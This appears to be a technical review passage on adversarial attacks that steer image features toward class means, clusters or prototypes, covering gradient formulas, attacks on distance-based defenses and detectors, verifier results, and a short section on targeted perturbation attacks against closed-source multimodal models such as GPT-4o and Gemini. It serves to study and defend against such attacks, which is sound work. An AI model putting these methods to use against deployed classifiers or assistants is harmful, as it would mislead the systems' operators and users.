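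Collapse can be almost complete even when a small change to an image gives it the wrong label. Suppose each image has one pixel, with values from 0.1 to 0.2 in class A and from 0.8 to 0.9 in class B. The network's only feature is tanh(1000(x − 0.21)), where x is the pixel value and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The network labels an image A if the feature is negative and B if it is positive. The feature is almost exactly −1 for every image in class A and 1 for every image in class B, so collapse is practically complete. But raising a pixel value from 0.2 to just over 0.21 is enough to make the network mislabel the image.

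If the feature were tanh(1000(x − 0.5)) instead, the class means and L would be almost the same, but the same image would need a change of 0.3. A network with a large L can therefore be fragile, but it isn't necessarily. Hess and colleagues add that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and that the usual estimates may be far too high, which would make the guaranteed distance too small to be very useful.

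The bound also suggests a defense, since it grows when features lie closer to their centers. Hess and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks to pull each image's features toward its class mean, and replaced softmax with a confidence score based on the distance to that mean. On 500 test images, the success rate of single-pixel attacks fell from 33–52% to 5–18%, with almost no change in accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from a rule that treats inputs far from every mean as outliers. Hess and colleagues did not try projected gradient descent, a much harder test.

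## Attacks that move an input's features toward another class's mean

A straight walk toward a class mean uses the network only to check labels. An attacker who has the network, or a similar one, can also use it to choose each step. The class mean then supplies the objective, a point in feature space for the image's features to approach, and the network's gradient supplies the direction in which to change the pixels. The usual procedure is:

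1. Compute the feature mean μ_k of each class k from training images.
2. Choose a target class t and define a loss that falls as the features approach its mean, such as D = ‖φ(x + δ) − μ_t‖².
3. Use projected gradient descent to lower D within the budget until the label changes or the steps run out.

The gradient of D with respect to the pixels is

∇D = 2Jᵀ(φ(x + δ) − μ_t)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The vector in parentheses is the remaining gap between the features and the mean. Multiplying by Jᵀ converts it into pixel changes, which are largest for pixels that strongly affect the features with the largest gaps.

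Suppose an image has two pixels and a network computes two features, one equal to ten times the first pixel and the other equal to the second pixel. If both features must rise by 1 to reach the mean, an ℓ2 gradient step changes the first pixel ten times as much as the second. The first feature then moves 100 times as far as the second, so the features don't move straight toward the mean. The early steps mostly change the feature that is most sensitive to the image, which helps an attacker who can change the image only slightly. If the features were the pixels themselves, J would be the identity matrix and the same ℓ2 steps would reproduce the mean attack.

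A feature mean is also a more reliable target than an average image. In the last layer's feature space, each label's region is convex, so it contains every average of its points. If the network classifies all training images of class t correctly, it must therefore also assign the label t to their feature mean, whereas it may assign a different label to the pixel average of those images.

As in pixel space, moving the features straight toward the target mean uses part of the perturbation budget to remove the image's own deviation from its class mean. If the classifier compares distances to feature means, the attacker can avoid this by lowering the lead of the correct class y over the target class t, ‖φ − μ_t‖² − ‖φ − μ_y‖². The gradient of this lead, 2Jᵀ(μ_y − μ_t), doesn't contain the deviation. Moving straight toward the target mean should waste less of the budget for training images than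 for new ones, whose features are more spread out.

D keeps falling after the label has changed, so an attacker who wants the nearest error has to stop early or shrink the budget. The features may still be far from the target when the label changes. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), an attack pushed the features of recordings toward a randomly chosen prototype, a reference point the classifier had learned. Classification became much worse, but a score for how well the features kept their original form stayed at 0.71 or higher, even at the largest budget.

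The same gradient can also help a network retain old classes as it learns new ones. Networks tend to forget old classes during this training, and developers may not have kept the old images. The method in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) alters images of new classes until their features approach an old class's stored prototype, then uses them in place of the missing images. It doesn't limit how much an image can change, because the altered images don't need to resemble the originals. It also adds random noise to the prototype so that the images' features don't all converge on one point.

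### Distances as class scores

Abdelkader and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a network's last layer at all. Their "headless" attacker has a substitute for the victim network, trained on the same data, but ignores the layer that turns its features into class scores. The attacker computes the feature mean of each class and uses the distances d_k = ‖φ(x + δ) − μ_k‖ as if they were the scores. The loss is the usual cross-entropy for the correct class:

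L = −d_y + ln Σ exp(d_k), summing over all classes k

The paper's formula for the attack maximizes this loss, but its description of the experiments minimizes it. An attack should minimize it, because the loss falls when d_y grows and when the other distances shrink, which moves the features away from their own class mean and toward the others. The formula as written would pull the features back toward their own mean. The signs are easy to confuse because an ordinary score is high for a likely class, whereas a distance is high for an unlikely one.

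Using distances as scores also makes the pull strongest toward the farthest wrong class, because the pull toward each wrong class is proportional to exp(d_k). If the attacker instead uses negated distances as scores and maximizes the loss, the pull is proportional to exp(−d_k) and is strongest toward the nearest one. The table shows the weights for an image whose features are 2 away from the mean of the correct class and 5 and 6 away from the means of two wrong classes.

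| Class | Distance | Distances, loss minimized | Negated distances, loss maximized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 2 | 0.99 away | 0.064 away |
| Nearer wrong class | 5 | 0.27 toward | 0.047 toward |
| Farther wrong class | 6 | 0.72 toward | 0.017 toward |

The smaller weights in the last column don't affect an attack that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, but the split between the wrong classes does. Minimizing the loss on plain distances directs 73% of the pull toward the farther class, while the negated version directs 73% toward the nearer one, so the negated version makes more sense for an attacker looking for the closest error. The difference disappears with only two classes, and it is small when all the wrong means are about equally far away, as they would be after neural collapse.

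Abdelkader and colleagues compared their attack with projected gradient descent on the substitute's real class scores. They made the perturbations in 20 steps on the substitute, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and applied them to other networks. Each cell gives the victim's accuracy under the centroid attack, followed by its accuracy under the ordinary attack.

| Budget | Another ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | SENet18 |
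|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% / 85.75% | 81.08% / 81.58% | 85.27% / 86.03% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% / 67.41% | 70.81% / 72.56% | 73.11% / 74.16% |
| 4/255 | 37.64% / 35.24% | 53.02% / 55.18% | 52.60% / 50.70% |
| 8/255 | 10.57% / 11.01% | 26.35% / 29.91% | 23.74% / 22.39% |

The centroid attack was stronger in nine of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than four percentage points. The ResNet-18 figures are averages of five runs and the others come from single runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In this setting, feature means evidently contain most of the last-layer information an attacker needs.

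However, the setting favors these attacks. When perturbations have to transfer, the substitute's exact scores are less useful because the victim has a different last layer. An attacker with the victim's own scores might gain more from using them. The budgets were also fixed, so the results don't show whether feature means lead to the nearest misclassified inputs.

### A defense built on preset centers

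Attacks based on distances in feature space did the most damage to a defense that used those distances for classification. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Pang, Xu and colleagues fixed one center per class, then trained the network to minimize half the squared distance between each image's features and the center of its class. The network labels an image by the center nearest to its features.

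These Max-Mahalanobis centers are fixed before training, not computed from data. They all have the same length, 10 in the main experiments, and are spread as far apart in angle as possible. Training pulls each class's features toward its center, so the class means end up close to the centers. Pang and colleagues expected the resulting dense clusters to make the network more robust.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that attacks using cross-entropy on the distances to the class centers reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%. The highest class score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. These values are consistent with negated squared distances, because ten evenly spaced centers, each 10 from the origin, are 14.9 apart, and 14.9² is about 222.

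A class whose score is 200 below the highest has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The loss is then flat around the image, so the attacker can't use its gradient to choose a direction. Dividing all the scores by a large constant makes the probabilities less extreme, but attacking this way lowered accuracy only to 18%.

Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the probabilities and directly minimized the squared distance to each wrong class's center, one class at a time. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

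The new objective worked partly because its gradient with respect to the features is twice the remaining gap, so it is large at the start of the search, where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The new objective also directs the search toward a single class. Even after rescaling, cross-entropy initially pulls the features almost equally toward all nine wrong centers. Because the ten centers sum to zero, these pulls combine into a push directly away from the image's own center. Features that start at that center would have to move 10 units in this direction to reach a boundary, compared with 7.5 units directly toward any other center. In practice, the pulls become unequal as soon as one wrong class gets closer than the rest.

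A higher cross-entropy also doesn't always bring the attacker closer to an error. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0 and two wrong classes have −0.1 each. The loss is 1.03, but the prediction is correct. If the wrong classes score 0.1 and −3 instead, the prediction is wrong, yet the loss is 0.77. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a linear example with three classes in which the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy leaves the predicted label unchanged, while targeting each wrong class separately finds an error within the same budget.

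Pang and colleagues attacked the defense with squared distances. At 8/255, they measured 26.6% accuracy under a targeted version of the attack and 24.8% under an untargeted one. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless write that the defense came without an analysis of adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defense.

Pang and colleagues' untargeted attack maximized the distance from the image's own center. This is a weak objective because the gradient of a squared distance is zero at the center, and features can move away from one center without approaching another. Their targeted attack minimized the same distance as Tramèr and colleagues' attack, but apparently for only one target class per image. Tramèr and colleagues most likely found much lower accuracy because they tried all nine other classes. Too few steps are a less likely reason, since Pang and colleagues report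 that accuracy had settled after 50 steps.

Another of their results suggested that the fixed-budget attacks were missing some errors. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack succeeded with an average ℓ2 change of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for a normally trained network. A change of 0.17 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image is less than 1/255 per pixel value.

The defended network's preset centers determine its boundaries exactly, so success against this defense doesn't necessarily carry over to attacks that use feature means in ordinary networks. Those means indicate the network's boundaries only if training has aligned them with the last-layer weights.

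An attacker can also aim for the features of a single real image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a classifier that used features from a VGG network and had a detector for suspicious inputs. The attack succeeded every time. If an altered image has the same features as an ordinary one, any statistic a detector computes from them will look ordinary too. Matching a class mean doesn't guarantee this, because there may be no real image whose features are close to the mean.

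### Distances that account for spread

Unlike straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which a class varies little. It uses the covariance matrix Σ of the features within a class:

D_M² = (φ − μ_t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_t)

The gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance with respect to the pixels is 2JᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ_t). In the earlier example with two measurements, an attacker who starts at one class mean and minimizes the Mahalanobis distance to the other moves perpendicular to the most accurate boundary, whereas one who minimizes Euclidean distance moves straight toward the other mean. Using Mahalanobis distance can therefore correct for a tilted boundary if the attacker can estimate Σ and the network's boundary has the tilt that Σ implies.

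In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) estimated the class means and one shared covariance matrix from the features of trained networks. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the network's own scores.

"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" describes a method that detects unusual inputs by their distance from every class mean. Before measuring the distance, the method takes one signed gradient step that moves the image's features toward the nearest mean, which separates ordinary and unusual images more clearly. In a test with a CIFAR-10 network, the unusual images were photographs of house numbers. With the detector set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the step raised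 the share of unusual images it caught from 54.5% to 92.3%. Replacing the nearest class with a target class would turn the same step into an attack.

The full detector, which combines several layers, caught 95.8% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. An attack on the class scores therefore leaves traces in the features even when it barely changes the pixels. An attacker who minimized the Mahalanobis distance to a target mean could change the label while leaving fewer traces, but might need a larger perturbation.

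If each class has its own covariance matrix, the boundaries are curved and the other class's mean can be a misleading target. Suppose one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The Mahalanobis distances to the two means are equal at 2, and also at −6 because the second class is more widely spread. An input at −3 is 5 away from the boundary at 2 but only 3 away from the boundary at −6, so the nearest error is in the direction away from the other class's mean.

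In *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a classifier of this type to identify which of three quantum processors produced a set of measurements. They compress 1,468 measurements to 119 numbers but have only 25 samples from one of the processors, so the plain covariance estimate has no inverse and they have to regularize it. An attacker who estimated a covariance matrix from a few images per class would face the same problem.

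The classifier's confidence depends on the distances to the claimed processor's centroid and to the nearest competing centroid. In white-box tests, a threshold on this confidence detected targeted ℓ2 attacks almost perfectly, and untargeted attacks were ineffective. Such thresholds are particularly hard for minimum-norm attacks to pass, because these attacks produce inputs just past the decision boundary, where the two distances are nearly equal. To exceed the threshold, the attacker has to move the input's features further toward the target's centroid.

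### Codebook centroids in robot localization

Centroids can also define an attack on a system that has no classes. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) describes an attack on systems that find a robot's position by matching its camera image to stored photographs. To save memory, these systems split an image's features into parts and replace each part with the nearest centroid from a codebook. The paper's main setup uses eight parts, with 256 centroids for each. The centroids come from k-means clustering, which groups similar vectors and averages each group, so they represent recurring patterns in the features rather than labeled classes.

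A part either keeps its centroid or switches abruptly to another, so the gradient of this choice is zero almost everywhere. Li and Shang replace the choice with probabilities based on the similarity between the part and each centroid. One of their losses lowers the probability of the original centroid, and another changes the whole distribution. Combining the two worked best. Unlike the targeted attacks above, their attack does not aim for a particular centroid, because any wrong match will mislead the robot.

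Their derivation contains a sign error much like the one in the headless attack. They minimize the cross-entropy between the original and altered probabilities, intending to drive them apart. But this cross-entropy equals a constant plus the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so minimizing it brings the distributions together. The attacker has to maximize the cross-entropy instead.

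The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on Pittsburgh250k, a collection of street photographs. It shows how often the system's first match was within 25 meters of the true position.

| Code length | No attack | Projected gradient descent | Combined centroid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 81.7% | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| 32 bits | 85.2% | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| 64 bits | 87.5% | 65.4% | 54.8% |

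Li and Shang's discussion gives 36.9% as the result for 32-bit codes, but their table shows that the result is for 16-bit codes. Longer codes were more robust, and the centroid attack beat the ordinary one at every code length.

### Targeted transfer attacks since 2025

Recent targeted attacks on unknown models make little use of class means. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes five methods that change the objective of a targeted attack, and none minimizes the distance to a class mean. The closest is a loss based on the angle between an image's features and the last layer's weight vectors. After neural collapse, using this loss would be similar to minimizing the distance to a class mean.

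Part of the reason may be that a class mean requires many images of the target class. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, consider an attacker who lacks the victim's training data and wants to target classes the attack has never seen. They point out that a single target image rarely represents its class well, because objects appear in different places. Earlier methods therefore summarized features with statistics such as the mean or standard deviation, but Gonçalves et al. say this scales poorly to many target classes.

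An alternative attack trains a second network to produce the perturbation from the original image and one target image. The training loss compares the two images' features in a middle layer, position by position. With a VGG-19 as the substitute and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack made a ResNet-50 assign 30.0% of images to the intended class, compared with 11.1% for the best earlier method. The 30.0% is an average over 800 ImageNet classes not used to train the attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate was only 9–13%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

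Attacks on multimodal language models, which accept images and text, usually aim to make the model describe an altered image as if it were a chosen target image, so there may be no class whose features can be averaged. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) describes a method that clusters the target image's local features and matches the altered image's features to the cluster centers. If the attack fails, the method increases the number of clusters.

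The attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for one perturbation that works on any image. It combines several views of the target because single random views make the objective too noisy. Averaging features over a class reduces noise similarly, but these views all show the same target. Combining views, along with the method's other changes, raised the success rate on new images by 23.7% for GPT-4o and 19.9% for Gemini 2.0 over the strongest earlier attack of its kind.

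## Clusters and local averages in place of one mean per class

A class mean can lie where the class has no members. Suppose class A lies around 0 on a line, while half of class B lies around −4 and the other half around 5. The mean of class B is 0.5, in the middle of class A, so an input at 1 that moves toward it never gets a different label. One remedy is to split class B into clusters with centers at −4 and 5. The other is to average only the few class B members nearest the input, which gives a center near 5. With either remedy, the input moves toward the boundary between the classes at about 2.5.

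### Splitting the data until each cluster has one label

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses cluster centers to decide where to search. It checks whether the network mislabels anything in a chosen region of the input space, instead of starting from one particular image. The regions come from k-means clustering, which starts with k random centers, assigns each input to the nearest one, and moves each center to the average of its inputs. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

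Ordinary k-means ignores labels. Gopinath and colleagues use them to decide which clusters to split further:

1. Set k to the number of classes and cluster all the labeled inputs.
2. Keep every cluster whose members all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again inside each mixed cluster, with k set to the number of labels in it.
4. Repeat until no mixed clusters remain.

The number of clusters therefore depends on how the classes are arranged. In a small illustration with stars and circles, the first round produces two mixed clusters, and the procedure ends with three clusters of stars and two of circles.

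Each final cluster has a centroid c and a label l. Its outer edge may lie where data are sparse and another class begins, so Gopinath and colleagues don't use the distance to the farthest member as the radius. They shrink it to the average distance from the members to the centroid, r. Their main hypothesis is that everything inside this smaller ball has the same true label:

if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, then the true label of x is l

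If the hypothesis holds, the network is wrong whenever it gives an input in the ball a different label. To make the hypothesis more plausible, they examine only the densest clusters, where density is the number of members divided by r.

Shrinking a cluster doesn't guarantee that its ball contains only one class. Suppose class A has one input at −6 and three at 2, and class B has inputs at 2.7 and 7.3. K-means may settle on centers at 0 and 5, because every input is then closest to the center of its own class. Each cluster has a single label, so the procedure stops. Class A's inputs are on average 3 from their center, so the ball runs from −3 to 3 and contains the class B input at 2.7. If the network labels that input correctly, the method will count it as an error. A researcher could catch such cases by checking each ball for labeled inputs from other classes.

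Gopinath and colleagues also warn that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label may match the network's and still be wrong for part of the region.

### Checking a whole cluster with a verifier

A gradient attack that finds no error proves nothing, but a verifier can prove that a region contains none. For each wrong label l′, Gopinath and colleagues ask a verifier called Reluplex whether there is an input x such that

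‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and s_l′(x) ≥ s_l(x)

where s is the network's score for a label. If no such input exists, the network never assigns the label l′ inside the region. If this holds for every wrong label, the whole region is safe. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample. The network may give this input a third label, because the query compares only two scores.

Gopinath and colleagues also use the centroid to choose the order in which they check target classes. They start with the wrong label that the network scores highest at the centroid and work down to the lowest, because Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that there is none.

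Small regions make the proof easier. The tested networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the region, the verifier can replace the neuron with a linear formula. It has to consider separate cases only for the other neurons.

Reluplex can handle ℓ1 distances, which are piecewise linear, but not ℓ2 distances. For one of their two networks, Gopinath and colleagues therefore formed the clusters with ℓ2 distance, then checked them with ℓ1 distance and the same r. They justify this with the inequality ‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖v‖₂, which is reversed. The correct inequality is ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁, because squaring ‖v‖₁ gives the sum of the squared coordinates plus products that are never negative.

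They conclude that every counterexample lies inside the original ball. This follows from the correct inequality, ‖x − c‖₂ ≤ ‖x − c‖₁, because any x with ‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r also has ‖x − c‖₂ ≤ r. If the printed inequality were true, the checked region could extend beyond the ball.

Using ℓ1 distance in place of ℓ2 weakens the proofs, because they cover only part of each ℓ2 ball. With r = 1, a point that differs from the centroid by (0.6, 0.6) has an ℓ2 distance of 0.85 but an ℓ1 distance of 1.2, so the verifier doesn't check it. In five dimensions, as in the network checked this way, the ℓ1 region fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

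### Results for aircraft advisories and digits

That network is part of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The network takes five inputs, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. Gopinath and colleagues grouped about 2.66 million labeled inputs into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster.

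| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proved safe against some wrong labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These numbers add up to 36, and the paper doesn't explain what happened with the other four clusters.

Not every counterexample was a realistic error. The network's developers wanted the other aircraft's relative heading and both aircraft's speeds to match those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore searched two slices of each of the six clusters. One slice fixed these three variables at the centroid's values, and the other fixed them at the cluster's most common combination. Two clusters had no counterexamples in these slices. In the other four, experts confirmed that the errors were valid but considered them unimportant border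 cases.

On MNIST, the procedure produced 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with only one. Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest and found counterexamples in all of them. In eight, they found one for every wrong label. In the other two, which were the densest, the only wrong label without a counterexample was the one with the lowest score at the centroid. This supports using the centroid's scores to rank target classes, although two clusters are little evidence.

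Digit clusters with more than one member were also much smaller, averaging about 13 images, compared with 375 inputs per cluster in the aircraft data. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that when a dense region splits into many tiny clusters, the inputs probably contain noise or redundant measurements. In that case, clustering more abstract features might work better.

A counterexample can lie anywhere in the ball, possibly far from every real input. To find the minimum-norm adversarial example for a particular image, an attacker still has to run a separate search around that image.

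### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 standard questions about ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. These questions concern preset input ranges instead of clusters, but current tools could probably settle most of the twelve clusters on which Reluplex ran out of time. The documentation for MATLAB, a common engineering program, now includes verifying these networks as a worked example (MathWorks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*).

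The ACAS Xu networks are tiny. According to Kaulen and colleagues, each has a total of 300 neurons across six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The *DeepSafe* paper describes eight layers of 300 neurons each, which is probably a mistake, because such a network would have hundreds of thousands of parameters.

The best tools compute guaranteed bounds on the values inside a network and split the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The table shows how many questions the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, answered on larger networks.

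| Network | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Two ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of parameters. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change. The transformer questions allow every pixel value to change by 1/255, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had removed the easiest ones. A cluster of photographs would typically cover much larger changes, so proving that a whole cluster is safe would be much harder.

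Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition included 50 questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly answered "safe" on 12, and another tool, CORA, did so on 18.

### Averaging the nearest members of a class

Unlike clusters, which are the same for every input, a local prototype depends on the input under attack. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) use local prototypes to find counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a model to make a different decision. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns how much more income would have led to approval.

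A counterfactual explanation should look like a member of the new class so that the new label is believable, whereas an adversarial example's true label stays the same.

Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate this with a model that values a house at less than £500,000. Increasing the number of bedrooms in the input may raise the estimate above that amount. But if the floor area stays the same, the house still doesn't resemble those in the higher price range, so the change is a poor explanation. An attacker who only wanted to fool the model could still use it.

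Their method needs a sample of training images but not their true labels, because the classifier itself labels them. It also needs an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The compressing half, the encoder E, turns each MNIST image of 784 pixels into 196 numbers. For each class i, the local prototype is the average of the K encodings nearest to that of the input x:

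p_i = (1/K) Σ E(x_k), summing over the K nearest examples of class i

The target class j is the wrong class whose local prototype is nearest to E(x). The method then looks for the change δ that minimizes

L = c · L_pred + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − A(x + δ)‖₂² + θ‖E(x + δ) − p_j‖₂²

The parameters c, β, γ and θ set the weights of the terms, which work as follows:

- L_pred is the original class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, but never less than −κ. It rewards a change of label but stops rewarding further confidence once another class leads by κ.
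- The two norms of δ keep the change small and restrict it to few pixels.
- The term with γ penalizes images that the full autoencoder, A, reconstructs badly, which suggests that they don't look like the training images.
- The term with θ pulls the altered image's encoding toward the local prototype.

The search returns the smallest change that altered the label at any step, with size measured by β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². This matters because the minimum of the loss may lie well past the decision boundary. Suppose the encoder leaves the input unchanged, and keep only the terms ‖δ‖₂² and θ‖x + δ − p_j‖₂². Setting the gradient to zero gives

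δ = (θ / (1 + θ)) · (p_j − x)

With θ = 10, the minimum is 91% of the way from x to the prototype, wherever the boundary is. A gradient search from x therefore moves straight toward the prototype, just as the mean attack moves toward a class mean.

### Search time and realism

Van Looveren and Klaise compared versions of this loss on MNIST, with K = 5 and 1,500 altered digits for each version. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each class and divided the reconstruction error of the new class's autoencoder by that of the original class's. A lower ratio means the altered digit looks more like the new class, and a ratio of 1 means it fits both equally well. All versions in the table also included the two norms of δ.

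| Other terms in the loss | Mean time | Gradient steps | Realism ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 s | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 s | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 s | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 s | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.93 s | 777 | 1.10 |

Adding the prototype to the prediction term cut the search time by 77%. Without the prototype, most of the search time went to finding a suitable value of c. The prototype also made the results more realistic, but even the best average ratio was above 1, so by this measure the altered digits still fit their original class slightly better than their new one.

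Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021) found in *DA-DGCEX* that the realism ratio can be misleading, because some digits with low ratios looked unrealistic. They also trained a network to produce counterfactual digits directly. In their test, it took 0.14 seconds per digit, compared with 17.40 for the prototype method, and the realism ratios were nearly the same.

The version with only the prototype doesn't need the classifier's gradients. An attacker who sees only the model's probabilities can estimate the gradients by changing each pixel slightly in both directions, but this takes 1,568 predictions per step on MNIST. The prototype version needs one prediction per step, to check whether the label has changed. In Van Looveren and Klaise's test, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds instead of 54.64. An attacker who sees only labels could also use this version, given an encoder and suitable sample images.

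However, the version without the prototype or autoencoder terms made the smallest changes. Van Looveren and Klaise say that most of its results resembled the original digits and were similar to adversarial examples. The prototype term therefore speeds up the search but can lead to a result farther from the original input. An attacker who wants the nearest error could use the term to find a first error, then drop it and reduce the change.

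The prototype also affected which classes the search reached. In a larger run of more than 5,000 digits, the version with only the prediction term turned 26% of them into 8s and 1.5% into 0s. Adding the prototype changed these shares to 12% and 7.6%. Both versions started from the same digits, so the full counts imply that at least a fifth of the digits ended up in a different class when the prototype was added. The nearest local prototype therefore doesn't reliably indicate which class the search would reach without it.

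### How many examples to average

Van Looveren and Klaise averaged K examples of a class, with K set to 2, 5, 20 or the size of the whole class. The results at first became more realistic as K grew. With a small K, the prototype is an average of examples close to the boundary, which may not be typical of their class. But averaging the whole class made the results less realistic, because the average then included digits that resembled other classes. This is direct evidence for using local averages instead of class means, though it concerns realism and not the distance to the nearest error.

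Duong and colleagues average the K nearest examples from outside the original class. They consider only two classes, so all these examples have the same label. With more classes, the examples could have different labels, and their average could fall in a region that belongs to none of those classes. They also penalize changes that violate causal relationships, such as changing a loan applicant's occupation without changing the education it requires.

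When no encoder is available, Van Looveren and Klaise use a single example as the prototype. They find the k-th nearest example of each wrong class in the original input space and pick the closest of these. They tested this on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case. Adding the prototype to the prediction term reduced the search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and the realism ratio from 2.07 to 0.94. Results were good for a broad range of k.

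### Comparing the four kinds of center

| Center | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One class mean | The class forms one compact group | One average per class, computed once |
| Cluster centroids | Inputs near a dense cluster's center share its label | Repeated clustering, then many centers to store or check |
| Local prototype | Nearby encodings represent the part of the class that matters | An encoder and a neighbor search for each input |
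| Single example | The chosen example is typical and has the right label | A neighbor search for each input |

Averaging fewer examples follows the shape of a class more closely but removes less noise. In the earlier Gaussian model with 3,072 dimensions, a single random example lies about 55σ from its class's true mean, the average of five about 25σ, and the average of 5,000 about 0.8σ. The nearest examples are not a random sample, so these figures don't apply exactly to local prototypes, but they show why a handful of raw images may give a poor direction even when a class has several groups. Sitawarin and Wagner, for instance, fooled a k-nearest-neighbor classifier far less often by moving an input toward a few nearby images than by moving it toward the class mean.

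The best choice also depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to test. Clustering takes more work at the start, but the attacker can reuse the centers for every input. For a few inputs, looking up their neighbors is simpler. If each class is one compact group, its mean takes less computation than either method and is less noisy.

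## Finding a starting direction when only the predicted label is visible

An attacker who sees only predicted labels depends heavily on the first direction of the search. If the goal is to get a dog image classified as "cat" and a query still returns "dog", the attacker can't tell whether the image has come any closer to "cat". An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to raise the target class's score even while that score is still far from the highest.

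For a direction d and target class t, let g(d) be the smallest distance at which the model changes its label to t:

g(d) = min { r > 0 : the label of x + r·d is t }

The attacker wants the direction d with the smallest g(d). If the path along d never enters the target class's region, g(d) is infinite, so the attacker has to find a direction that reaches the target class before trying to shrink the change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that most label-only attacks concentrate on the shrinking and choose their first direction carelessly, for example from random noise.

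A simple starting direction can be enough when any wrong label counts. RayS, an attack that starts by brightening every pixel equally, fooled an ImageNet network on 93.4% of images within 5,000 queries while changing each pixel value by at most 0.03. *GuidedRay* tested RayS with a randomly chosen target class and found that it never succeeded, even when the limit was raised to 0.2.

### Interpolating toward an example of the target class

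The usual solution is to start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, do this because the model almost never assigns random noise to a particular target class. Their attack, qFool, moves the input toward the target-class image and uses binary search to find a point on the boundary. The mean attack also searches along a line, but in qFool the far end is certain to have the target label.

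The attack then refines the boundary point:

1. Query the model at n points scattered closely around P. Give each random offset ηᵢ a weight zᵢ of +1 if the label is the target class and −1 if it is not.
2. Add up the weighted offsets. The parts that run along the boundary tend to cancel, so the sum, Σ zᵢηᵢ, points roughly at right angles to the boundary.
3. Take a short step from P in that direction, into the target class.
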